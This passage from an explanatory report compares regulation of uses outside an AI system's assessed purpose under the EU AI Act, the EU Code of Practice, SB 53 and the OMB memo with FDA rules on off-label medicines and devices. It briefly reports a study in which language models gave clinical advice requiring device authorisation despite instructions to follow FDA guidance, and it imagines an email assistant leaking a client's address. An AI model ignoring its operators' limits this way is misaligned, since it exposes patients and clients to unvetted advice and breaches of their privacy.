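| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |

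Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of the self-assessment, which requires no outside approval before the first customer starts using the system. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems, and then confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

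This is default-deny, but the company that wants to sell the system decides whether it passes. AI companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness, but under the law, the EU wrote the requirements and gave authorities the power to demand the documents, order corrections and impose fines. The Commission may later require outside assessment for more of the listed uses.

Providers still lack most of the technical standards that would set out in detail how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. A provider that meets a recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements.

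#### What triggers a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or modifies its intended purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The trigger is broader than Google's, because an unchanged system can need a new assessment if its purpose changes. But it might not cover a change of scale. If an employer goes from ranking 50 applicants a year to 50,000, the purpose may be the same, but a bias in the system would affect many more people.

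#### The postponed dates

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to December 2, 2027, for listed uses and August 2, 2028, for regulated products, because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. Until the December 2027 date, the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for ranking job applicants, which is a listed use.

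Older systems may stay exempt for longer. If a provider first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to the tool only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could start using the unchanged tool in 2029 without the protections that a newer tool would need. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For other systems, the exemption may still not last long, because AI providers change their products often.

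### When a provider sells a system for everything

Intended purpose is easy to determine for a CV-ranking tool but much harder for a general assistant whose provider advertises help with "any office task". That phrase covers ranking applicants along with thousands of harmless tasks, and the provider may never have thought about hiring.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on May 19, 2026, covers systems that a provider's materials present as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The Commission would treat such a system's intended purpose as including those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The whole system would then count as high-risk.

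A provider has to describe any limits on a system's use clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials, including its usage policy and technical documents. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

Paragraph 12 thus reverses the usual effect of a prohibited-use list, because leaving hiring off the list would make the provider responsible for that use. The result resembles the US presumption about new types of medical device, but it is easier to avoid, because the AI provider only has to exclude the high-risk uses consistently and doesn't have to test anything.

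The guidelines are still a draft, and the wording of paragraph 12 could change. The consultation closed on July 23, and the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

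### When a user becomes the provider

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system after its original provider has released it, or substantially modifies one, takes on a provider's duties under the Act. So does anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" so that it becomes high-risk.

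The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but normally has to help the new provider. The July 2026 amendment specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It also let authorities fine a company that doesn't cooperate. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

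### Ranking job applicants with a general assistant

Suppose the florist opens a second shop in 2028 and receives 60 job applications by email. She asks her general-purpose assistant, which went on sale earlier that year, to rank them. The assistant already has access to the mailbox and needs no new tools. Her duties depend on what its provider has told customers:

| What the provider tells customers | Is the assistant high-risk when sold? | Who must assess it for hiring | Must the provider help the florist comply? |
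| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It helps with any office task; hiring isn't mentioned | Yes, under paragraph 12 | The provider, before selling it | Yes, with instructions for safe use |
| All its materials exclude ranking applicants | No | The florist, before she ranks anyone | No |
| The terms exclude ranking applicants, but an advert shows the assistant picking the "top five candidates" | Yes, under paragraph 12 | The provider, before selling it | Yes, with instructions for safe use |

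If the provider is silent, the florist is an ordinary deployer of a high-risk system. She has to follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the assistant, and tell applicants that she is using AI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* adds that people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the main factors behind it. The provider has the heavier duties of risk management, documentation and conformity assessment.

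If the provider excludes hiring throughout its materials, that responsibility falls on the florist. Using the assistant to rank applicants arguably changes its intended purpose and makes her the provider of a high-risk system. She would have to document how the assistant works and show that it meets requirements on accuracy and data quality, although the company that built it owes her no information. She almost certainly can't do this, so the Act in effect bans her from using the assistant this way. She could instead buy a dedicated hiring tool that its provider has already assessed.

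It isn't settled whether someone can change a system's intended purpose just by using it, because the Act defines that purpose by what the provider intends. On a narrower reading, Article 25 covers only people who repurpose a system more deliberately, for example by building it into a hiring product, and the florist has simply misused the assistant. But Article 25 expressly includes deployers, who are by definition users. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

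If the provider's terms exclude hiring but its advert promotes it, the florist has the same duties under the AI Act as if the provider had said nothing about hiring. She may also be breaking her contract with the provider, which could close her account even though its advert promoted that use.

#### Where paragraph 12 and Article 25 conflict

Suppose the silent provider considers its assistant an ordinary product and never assesses it. Under paragraph 12, the assistant was high-risk from the start, so the provider has broken the law. But because nobody has classified it as high-risk, a literal reading of Article 25 could make the florist its provider and release the original provider from its duties. The better reading is that the florist hasn't changed the assistant's intended purpose, which already included hiring under paragraph 12. This reading also prevents a company from escaping its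 duties by ignoring them.

The conflict would be sharper if the Court rejected paragraph 12. The silent provider's assistant would then not be high-risk when sold, and the florist could become the provider by ranking applicants. The silent provider would at least have to help her, since it never excluded the use. The company with the misleading advert might refuse to help, citing its terms of service. She could answer that it hadn't "clearly specified" anything, but by then she would already have ranked the applicants.

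The florist and the company might also answer to different authorities. If the company developed both the assistant and the model behind it, the EU's AI Office supervises the company, with some exceptions. A national authority supervises the florist. The florist and the company could each tell their own authority that the other is the provider.

Paragraph 12 and Article 25 give companies a reason to exclude high-risk uses consistently, because doing so keeps an assistant out of the high-risk category and frees the company from having to help anyone who repurposes it. This could steer employers towards tools that have been assessed for hiring. But if employers ignore the exclusion, applicants could be worse off, because responsibility for the assessment would fall only on the employer, who might be a florist unaware that she needs one.

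### Objections to these rules

Before the consultation opened, lawyers were already worried that companies could become providers by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, who called the provisions potentially a "massive time bomb". In the article's example, Microsoft prohibits customers from using Copilot, its AI assistant, to filter job applications, but one customer's employee does so anyway. The employer could then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

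Paragraph 12 reduces this danger when a provider is silent or sends mixed messages, because it leaves the duties with the provider. It doesn't help when the provider properly excludes the use, as Microsoft does in the example. For most breaches, the Act caps a small business's fine at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A florist with annual sales of €400,000 could still be fined up to €12,000 for sorting 60 emails.

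Providers object on different grounds, arguing that paragraph 12 stretches the wording of the Act. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the European Commission repeats the distinction in paragraph 10 of the draft. Yet in paragraph 12, foreseeability helps determine what the provider intended. A company that advertises an assistant for drafting and scheduling might not intend anyone to use it for hiring, even if it could predict that some people would.

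This objection is strong if foreseeability alone can make a system high-risk, but paragraph 12 also requires the provider to have presented the system as broadly applicable. A company that promises help with any office task has little reason to complain when customers use its system that way. The objection is stronger for a company that advertises its product more narrowly, even though the product can do much more.

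Another concern is that the high-risk category would become too broad to be useful. A general assistant could in principle score exams, assess loans, examine asylum claims and rank applicants. Assessing it for everything in Annex III isn't realistic, so the provider will exclude those uses, and customers will lose some that would have been beneficial. Those customers can still turn to a provider willing to assess a particular use, and that seems a reasonable burden when the use affects somebody's job or right to asylum. The bigger problem is that customers can ignore a written exclusion, because neither paragraph 12 nor Article 25 requires the provider to block hiring requests or check whether customers are making them.

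### A ban that doesn't depend on the stated purpose

The July 2026 amendment includes one rule that a provider can't avoid by changing how it markets a system's purpose. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

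The European Union lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. The provider must consider how people will try to get around these safeguards, and must correct misuse that it observes or others report. A general image generator with weak filters could therefore be illegal even if all its materials prohibit such images. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making them.

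This rule also gives providers an argument against paragraph 12. When the EU wanted to regulate foreseeable results as well as intended ones, it named both, which it didn't do in the general definition of intended purpose. The argument isn't conclusive, because lawmakers wrote the two provisions two years apart to address different problems.

A similar rule for hiring would be harder to write. An intimate image of a real person made without consent is harmful whoever asks for it, but an assistant can't always tell whether it is ranking CVs for an employer, a teacher preparing an exercise or an applicant curious about the competition.

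### What the Code of Practice asks about later changes

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that people build with them. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet requested standards that would create such a presumption for these models, according to European Parliament Research.

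The Code's safety and security chapter deals with deployment context more directly than the rest of EU AI law. Developers who sign it agree to tell the AI Office how people have used a model and how they are expected to use it. They also agree to test the model with tools and scaffolding similar to those it is likely to have when deployed. Testing a model only as a chatbot would not be enough if the developer plans to give it a browser and a mailbox. Developers should also consider how people use similar models, unless they can rule out the same use of their own.

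Signatories report their assessment to the AI Office when they release the model, but they don't need approval. They must update the report if they have reason to believe their grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. The Code's examples include a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies, access to additional tools, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems. If a signatory plans the change, it should update the report before making the change. It generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months anyway.

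Unlike Google's trigger and the examples in OpenAI's 2025 framework, these triggers cover what customers do with an unchanged model. One florist connecting a mailbox wouldn't make a material difference, but a million customers doing so might. The Code still wouldn't require anyone to assess how well the model ranks job applicants, because an unfair shortlist isn't a systemic risk as the Code defines it.

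A trigger of this kind works only if somebody watches for changes. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part of the Code that requires developers to assign this work. They must define who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. They must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Developers could still miss a new use, but the AI Office would then have someone to question.

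### California requires disclosure

California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time a developer releases such a model, it must have published a report that states the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

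A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a safety framework. If it fails to publish what the law requires, it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 attaches no duties to uses that the developer's report leaves out. If a developer lists programming and research as intended uses and an employer ranks job applicants with the model, neither has broken SB 53, although laws against discrimination in hiring still apply. Developers also have little reason to describe the intended uses narrowly. In California, "general-purpose assistance" may be enough to fill in that part of the report, whereas in the EU, advertising a system for every task could make it high-risk.

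Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A customer's new use of an unchanged model doesn't require one. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The state doesn't approve or refuse the internal use.

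### US federal agencies must stop uses that lack safeguards

Federal agencies work under a stricter rule for their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued the rule in April 2025 as part of memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Using AI to rank applicants for federal jobs would normally meet this definition if the agency relied mainly on the ranking.

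Before starting a high-impact use, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice, and assess the likely effects. It must also monitor the system, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these safeguards to their existing uses. If a high-impact use still lacks them, the agency must stop that use until the safeguards are in place.

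The agency, as the user, has to produce evidence about its own context, which makes sense because it knows which jobs it is filling, who applies and how much its staff rely on the ranking. Lack of access to the vendor's model doesn't excuse it from testing, because it can submit sample cases and examine the answers. The florist could do the same with 60 old applications, but that would cover only part of what the EU Act requires in a provider's assessment.

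There are two main exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing if applying it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. Agencies can also stage access to a new use by running pilots without all the safeguards, as long as the pilots are limited in size and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them.

The agency decides which of its uses are high-impact, and its own officer grants the waivers. The memorandum also doesn't cover national security systems, so it wouldn't have determined whether Claude was ready for autonomous weapons.

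### Which default does each rule set?

The rules differ in their starting point and in what it takes to change it:

| Rule | Default for a use that nobody has assessed | What changes the default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, uses on no list | Default-permit | The EU adds the use to a list |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses, once the rules apply | Default-deny | A conformity assessment, usually by the provider |
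| Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, for broadly marketed systems | Presumes the high-risk category | The provider consistently excludes high-risk uses |
| EU ban on non-consensual intimate images, for systems that foreseeably produce them | Default-deny | Adequate safeguards, if such images aren't the system's purpose |
| EU Code of Practice, for a model already on the market | Default-permit | A material change in tools or use requires a new look at the risks |
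| California's SB 53 | Default-permit, with disclosure about the model | Nothing in SB 53 itself |
| OMB memorandum, high-impact uses by US agencies | Default-deny, with staged access through pilots | The required safeguards or a written waiver |

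## What happens when approved medicines and devices are used off-label?

For the same untested use, US medical law applies default-deny to companies and default-permit to doctors. A company generally may not sell a medicine or device for a use that the FDA hasn't approved or cleared, but a doctor may prescribe an approved product for other uses if she judges that it suits her patient. Doctors have prescribed off-label for decades, so researchers have been able to measure how often they do it and how often it harms patients.

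### Why companies and doctors face different rules

Suppose a company has approval to sell a drug for epilepsy, and some doctors think it also relieves nerve pain. To sell it for pain, the company has to study it in people with pain and submit the results to the FDA. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) gives two reasons for this requirement. Evidence for one use "provides no guarantee of the effectiveness or safety of additional uses", and penalties after the sale come too late for patients who have already taken the drug. Even a drug that has no effect can harm patients if they take it instead of one that works.

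Doctors must treat patients who have tried every approved treatment or who are unlike anyone in the trials, and the FDA accepts that off-label use may be most common in these cases. In 1997, Congress barred the FDA from interfering when a practitioner with a legitimate relationship with a patient uses a legally marketed device to treat any condition the patient has.

The label binds the company but not the doctor, whereas a US pesticide label also binds the user. But patients can still sue doctors for malpractice, states can withdraw their licences, and federal law restricts a few products, such as human growth hormone, to authorised uses.

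Restricting what the company can advertise also gives it a reason to run trials. If it could advertise the epilepsy drug for pain without testing, it would gain little by paying for a study. But the incentive is weak, because the company earns money when doctors prescribe the drug for pain on their own initiative. Once the patent has expired, the company may never recover the cost of a trial.

### What companies may say about unapproved uses

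The FDA determines a product's intended use from its label, its advertising and anything else the company says or does. A product doesn't gain a new intended use just because the company knows that doctors prescribe it off-label. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act go further by counting foreseeable uses against a provider that markets its system broadly.

Under the FDA's 2025 guidance, a company may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines or textbook chapters about an unapproved use. The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company must include the information doctors need to judge their weaknesses. The FDA then won't treat the mailing by itself as evidence of a new intended use. It is more cautious about company-written slides, because no independent editor has checked them. As of March 2026, the FDA still marked the guidance as not for current implementation,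 pending the White House budget office's decision on the paperwork involved.

Insurers need information about a product before it is approved, because they plan their budgets before then. Cooley's *What Can You Tell Payors Preapproval?* (2026) explains that companies may give insurers factual study results if the companies disclose that the product is unapproved and don't describe it as safe or effective.

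The epilepsy drug gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, shows why the FDA worries about off-label promotion. In 2004, its maker, Warner-Lambert, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million for promoting the drug for unapproved uses, including pain and bipolar disorder. But free-speech law limits such prosecutions. In 2012, a federal appeals court in New York overturned a sales representative's conviction because it rested on truthful speech about a lawful off-label use.

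#### Warnings about likely off-label use

For many devices, the FDA can act before off-label use begins. Most companies get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA normally has to judge the intended use by the proposed label. But if the agency finds it reasonably likely that people will use the device for something else and that this could cause harm, it can require a statement about that use in the labelling. It must first consult the company and put its finding in writing.

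Some bile duct stents carried a warning that nobody had established their safety and effectiveness in blood vessels, but doctors kept placing them in leg arteries. Usage policies for AI models rarely include warnings that identify a use as untested without forbidding it. Such warnings also depend on users reading them and taking them seriously.

### How European rules differ

The European Union also separates selling from prescribing. Companies may not advertise a medicine outside its approved terms, but EU law leaves prescribing largely to the member states. Italy keeps a list of off-label uses that its health service will pay for. France's medicines agency can set up a temporary framework for a single off-label use, with a treatment protocol and patient follow-up. This resembles staged access, except that the framework may open the use to every suitable patient at once.

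In the EU, device makers may not suggest uses beyond a device's intended purpose. Once the device is on sale, they must also look for systematic off-label use and check whether the intended purpose is still correct. Under US law, a company faces no consequences for knowing that its product is used off-label.

### How common and how harmful is off-label prescribing?

The best-known estimate for the United States comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006). It covered 160 commonly prescribed drugs, using a 2001 national survey that linked each drug to the diagnosis it was for. About 21% of use was off-label, or some 150 million recorded uses. Of that off-label use, 73% had little or no scientific support, so about 15% of all use of these drugs was off-label with little or no support.

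Individual drugs differed widely from the average. Off-label prescriptions made up 83% of gabapentin use and 81% of the use of amitriptyline, an old antidepressant. Only 4% of off-label use of psychiatric drugs had strong evidence behind it. Treatments with little evidence may still work, since nobody had done a good trial for many of these uses.

Measuring harm is harder, because US doctors don't usually have to record why they prescribe a drug. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale and colleagues, 2016) used an electronic record system in Quebec that requires doctors to record the reason. The study followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009, and counted the adverse events that doctors recorded. According to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked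 strong evidence. The off-label share is lower than in the American survey, which covered selected drugs and office-based doctors of all kinds.

| Kind of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Risk compared with on-label use, after adjustment (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label, without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
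| Off-label, with strong evidence | Not given in the abstract | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

If 1,000 people take a new drug for ten months, these rates imply about 12 or 13 adverse events for on-label use and 22 for off-label use without strong evidence. Eguale and colleagues say that well-supported off-label use carries the same risk as on-label use, but their confidence interval is also compatible with a 38% increase, so it would be safer to say that they found no clear difference.

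The study was observational, and doctors may turn to off-label drugs for sicker patients. That could explain part of the extra risk, but it doesn't easily explain why most of the increase disappeared where the evidence was strong. The study also measured only harms, so it can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall. Still, the quality of the evidence seems to have mattered more than whether the FDA or its Canadian counterpart had approved the use, and a rule that treats every unapproved use alike would ignore differences in that evidence.

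Doctors also need to know which uses have support. American Medical News (2009) reported a national survey in which US physicians correctly identified whether a drug was approved for a given use only about half the time. This doesn't prove that they prescribed badly, because a doctor can know the evidence for a use without knowing its legal status. But many evidently weren't prescribing off-label deliberately.

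More recent figures also depend on changes to the labels. *Off-Label Prescribing of Psychotropic Medication, 2005–2013* used later years of the American survey and found that expanded labels were associated with more prescribing of some psychiatric drugs. Approval can encourage a previously off-label use. It also lowers the off-label rate even if doctors prescribe exactly as before, which makes rates from different years hard to compare.

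### A cancer drug that became standard eye care

The FDA approved bevacizumab, a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels, for bowel cancer in 2004. Leaking blood vessels at the back of the eye cause wet macular degeneration, a common form of blindness in older people. In 2005, eye doctors began injecting small amounts of bevacizumab into the eyes of patients with the disease, and many of them saw better.

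Genentech, which makes bevacizumab, had developed a related drug, ranibizumab, specifically for the eye. Ranibizumab cost about $2,000 a dose, compared with about $50 for bevacizumab, so the company had little reason to test the cheaper drug against it. The US National Eye Institute paid for the comparison instead. The trial enrolled 1,208 patients, and researchers published the first results in 2011. After a year of monthly injections, patients on bevacizumab could read an average of 8.0 more letters on an eye chart than before treatment, and patients on ranibizumab 8.5 more.

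Serious adverse events, mainly hospital stays, were more common with bevacizumab (24% of patients compared with 19%). Many involved conditions that nobody had linked to the drug, so the trial left it unclear whether bevacizumab caused them. Doctors around the world still adopted it as a standard treatment. Under a strict default-deny rule, many patients would have had to wait years or pay far more.

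The new use also added a step that the cancer approval had not covered. Pharmacies had to divide each vial, sized for cancer treatment, into many small syringes, and in 2011 contaminated syringes infected at least 12 patients in the Miami area. A customer who adds unreliable software around a well-tested model can create a similar risk, even though the model itself is unchanged.

### Fenfluramine and phentermine

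Doctors combined two weight-loss drugs in the 1990s, with much worse results. The FDA had approved phentermine in 1959 and fenfluramine in 1973, each for short-term use. In a 121-person trial published in 1992, those on both drugs lost about 14 kg on average over 34 weeks, compared with about 5 kg on a placebo. Diet clinics began prescribing the combination, often for long periods. In 1996, US doctors wrote more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs.

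In July 1997, doctors at the Mayo Clinic and in Fargo, North Dakota, reported unusual heart valve damage in 24 women who had taken the diet drugs fenfluramine and phentermine together. The FDA then gathered heart scans of 291 patients, and about 30% had abnormal valves. In September, the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and a closely related drug, dexfenfluramine. Later studies with better comparison groups found lower rates, but they confirmed that fenfluramine damages valves and that longer use raises the risk.

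The 1992 trial couldn't have revealed the heart damage, because the researchers didn't scan the participants' hearts. The 3/n rule assumes that testers recognise every failure, so even a million participants might not have helped. Doctors noticed the damage partly because it was rare in women of that age. If the drugs had instead caused heart attacks in older men, which are common, doctors might have taken much longer to suspect the drugs.

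Default-deny might not have prevented all of the harm either. The FDA approved dexfenfluramine for longer use in 1996, and it caused the same damage in patients who took it as the label directed. But a requirement to test the combination for as long as people actually took it would at least have delayed millions of prescriptions.

In 2020, the FDA approved fenfluramine again, this time for seizures in Dravet syndrome, a severe form of childhood epilepsy, and required regular heart scans. The drug was still dangerous, but doctors now knew what to look for, and these patients had more to gain from it.

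### Cleared AI devices outside their clearance

The same split applies to software that the FDA clears as a medical device. A company can get an image-reading program cleared for adults' X-rays, and a radiologist can then use it on a child's. Children's bones have growth plates, which software trained on adults' X-rays can misread as fractures.

The FDA has already seen this kind of problem with software that detects blocked arteries in the brain. In April 2022, it reminded doctors that some of this software is only for moving urgent scans to the front of the queue. It doesn't diagnose strokes and may not check every artery where a blockage can occur. A doctor who takes no alert to mean no blockage is using the software outside its clearance, even though the scans and patients are the same as before.

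Hospitals can also start an off-label use without anyone choosing it for a particular patient. If an administrator sends every chest X-ray through a program cleared only for adults, children's X-rays go through it too. Medicine permits off-label use by default because a doctor judges each case, but here the doctor's judgement comes after the program has run, if at all.

Unlike a pill, software can detect some off-label uses. An image file normally includes the patient's age, so the manufacturer can make the program reject a child's X-ray or show a warning. The manufacturer could also count such attempts to learn which untested uses doctors want.

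### Chatbots that give medical advice

The FDA has never reviewed or cleared a general chatbot for any use, so medical use of one isn't strictly off-label. Whether the agency can regulate a chatbot depends mainly on the use its developer intends. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers of general-purpose models tell people not to use them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly does. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, and cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health.

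Software made for clinicians can also be exempt from device rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that under a 2016 law, decision-support software isn't a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images, for example, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on them.

The FDA loosened its reading of these criteria in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the agency now intends not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. According to CITI Program, software that advises patients or caregivers generally still counts as a device. The FDA issued the change without asking for public comment, and *A Busy Day in the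 (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for a revision of this size.

A language model may cross these lines even when told not to. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, gave two popular models clinical scenarios and instructions to comply with the FDA's guidance. Both readily gave the kind of advice that would require authorisation as a device. Newer models may follow such instructions better. An instruction offers some control over a model's output, whereas a label can't change what a drug does in the body, but that control is limited.

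### The FDA's position in 2026

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that contain AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, counts one exception, a language model device from UpDoc that the agency cleared in December 2025. The spokesperson and Innolitics may define generative AI differently, because Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer over a fixed treatment protocol.

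In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For now, a company that wants to sell a generative AI device has to use the existing procedures.

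The FDA is considering an approach similar to how medicine examines doctors, who aren't tested on every case they might meet. The agency doubts that anyone can test a generative device on every possible input, so it would combine broad benchmarks with checks in realistic clinical settings. One option is a silent trial, in which the device runs on real patients' data but doctors don't see its answers.

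*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency would evaluate the final product as people will use it, not just the underlying model. A model developer could voluntarily file confidential information about its model for device makers to cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA thus wouldn't accept that a device is safe just because another product runs on the same model.

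The required evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much damage a wrong answer could do. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation wouldn't lower its risk rating. Testers would check whether a device stays within its intended use during long conversations or when users try to push it beyond that use, and refusing too much would also count as a failure.

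The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly supports this because a study before launch captures only one version of a product at one time. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Monitoring also doesn't limit how many patients use a faulty device before somebody notices the fault. The agency would have to restrict early access as well to limit that number.

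It is trying something similar in a pilot programme called TEMPO, which exempts some companies from the usual authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to bear responsibility, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. These groups have an interest in avoiding liability. But if they are right, their argument weakens the case for giving doctors the same freedom with AI that they have with drugs, because that freedom assumes that a doctor can judge the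 product.

### Which of medicine's safeguards does AI have?

Medicine can afford default-permit for doctors partly because of safeguards that most AI uses lack:

| Safeguard | Doctor prescribing a drug off-label | Person asking a chatbot for medical advice | Florist using an email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trained person judges each case | Yes | Only if the person also sees a clinician | No; the florist may review messages, but isn't trained to spot a model's failures |
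| Someone has a professional duty of care | Yes, the doctor | Not clearly | No, though contract and consumer law may apply |
| A regulator collects reports of harm | Yes | Not as a matter of routine | No |
| The seller needs approval to promote the use | Yes | Only if it promotes the chatbot for a medical purpose that makes it a device | No |

The florist is more like a patient who prescribes for herself than like a doctor. She decides to connect the mailbox, benefits from it, and has no training in how the model fails. Some AI deployments are closer to medicine. For example, a bank's security team that tests an agent before each new task has expertise and a duty to its employer, though usually no duty to the customers whose data the agent can reach.

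Off-label prescribing puts the patient at risk rather than the doctor, which is why the doctor's duty of care matters. Malpractice law gives the doctor a reason to take that risk seriously. By contrast, when a florist's AI assistant sends a client's address to a stranger, the client has never had a professional relationship with anyone who chose the assistant.

Even in medicine, many harms go unreported. US drug companies must pass on the reports they receive, but reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors. Regulators also often don't know how many people took a drug for a given purpose, so they can't turn a count of reports into a rate. Researchers could compare off-label and on-label use in Quebec because the records there included both harms and the purpose of each prescription.

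AI companies could do better than this in one respect, because they can often see how people use their models. OpenAI already replays past conversations to forecast misbehaviour. A company could classify a sample of conversations by purpose, find the untested uses that are growing fastest, and count visible failures in each. It would still miss whatever happens after the conversation, such as a client leaving because of a bad email. Contracts with business customers may also forbid it from looking at their data.

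### When one model fails for everyone

Doctors who prescribe off-label make separate decisions, so their mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose 10,000 patients each see a different doctor, and each doctor has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake. If the mistakes are independent, they affect about 100 patients, and almost never fewer than 70 or more than 130. Now suppose all 10,000 patients ask the same model, and there is a 1% chance it has a flaw that gives every one of them the wrong answer. The expected number of patients affected is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

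A flaw in a model rarely affects everyone, because the model's answers vary with the wording of the question. Doctors don't decide independently, as the fenfluramine prescriptions show, because they read the same journals and hear from the same salespeople. But the combination of fenfluramine and phentermine took about four years to spread from a published trial to millions of prescriptions, while a developer can change the model behind every customer's assistant in a day.

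Shared failures do have advantages. If a flaw affects most users and its effects are visible at once, a small trial will probably reveal it, and one update can fix every copy. But a small trial can miss a flaw triggered only by emails about a particular kind of refund, and among a million florists that flaw could cause thousands of mistakes on the same afternoon. Each affected florist would see one strange email and might not think to report it.

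When a developer turns on mailbox access for all its customers, its decision is more like a drug company's decision to sell a drug than a doctor's decision to prescribe it. Customers can't use their own judgement to limit how many others the same fault will affect.

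## How do other industries treat uses outside the assessed conditions?

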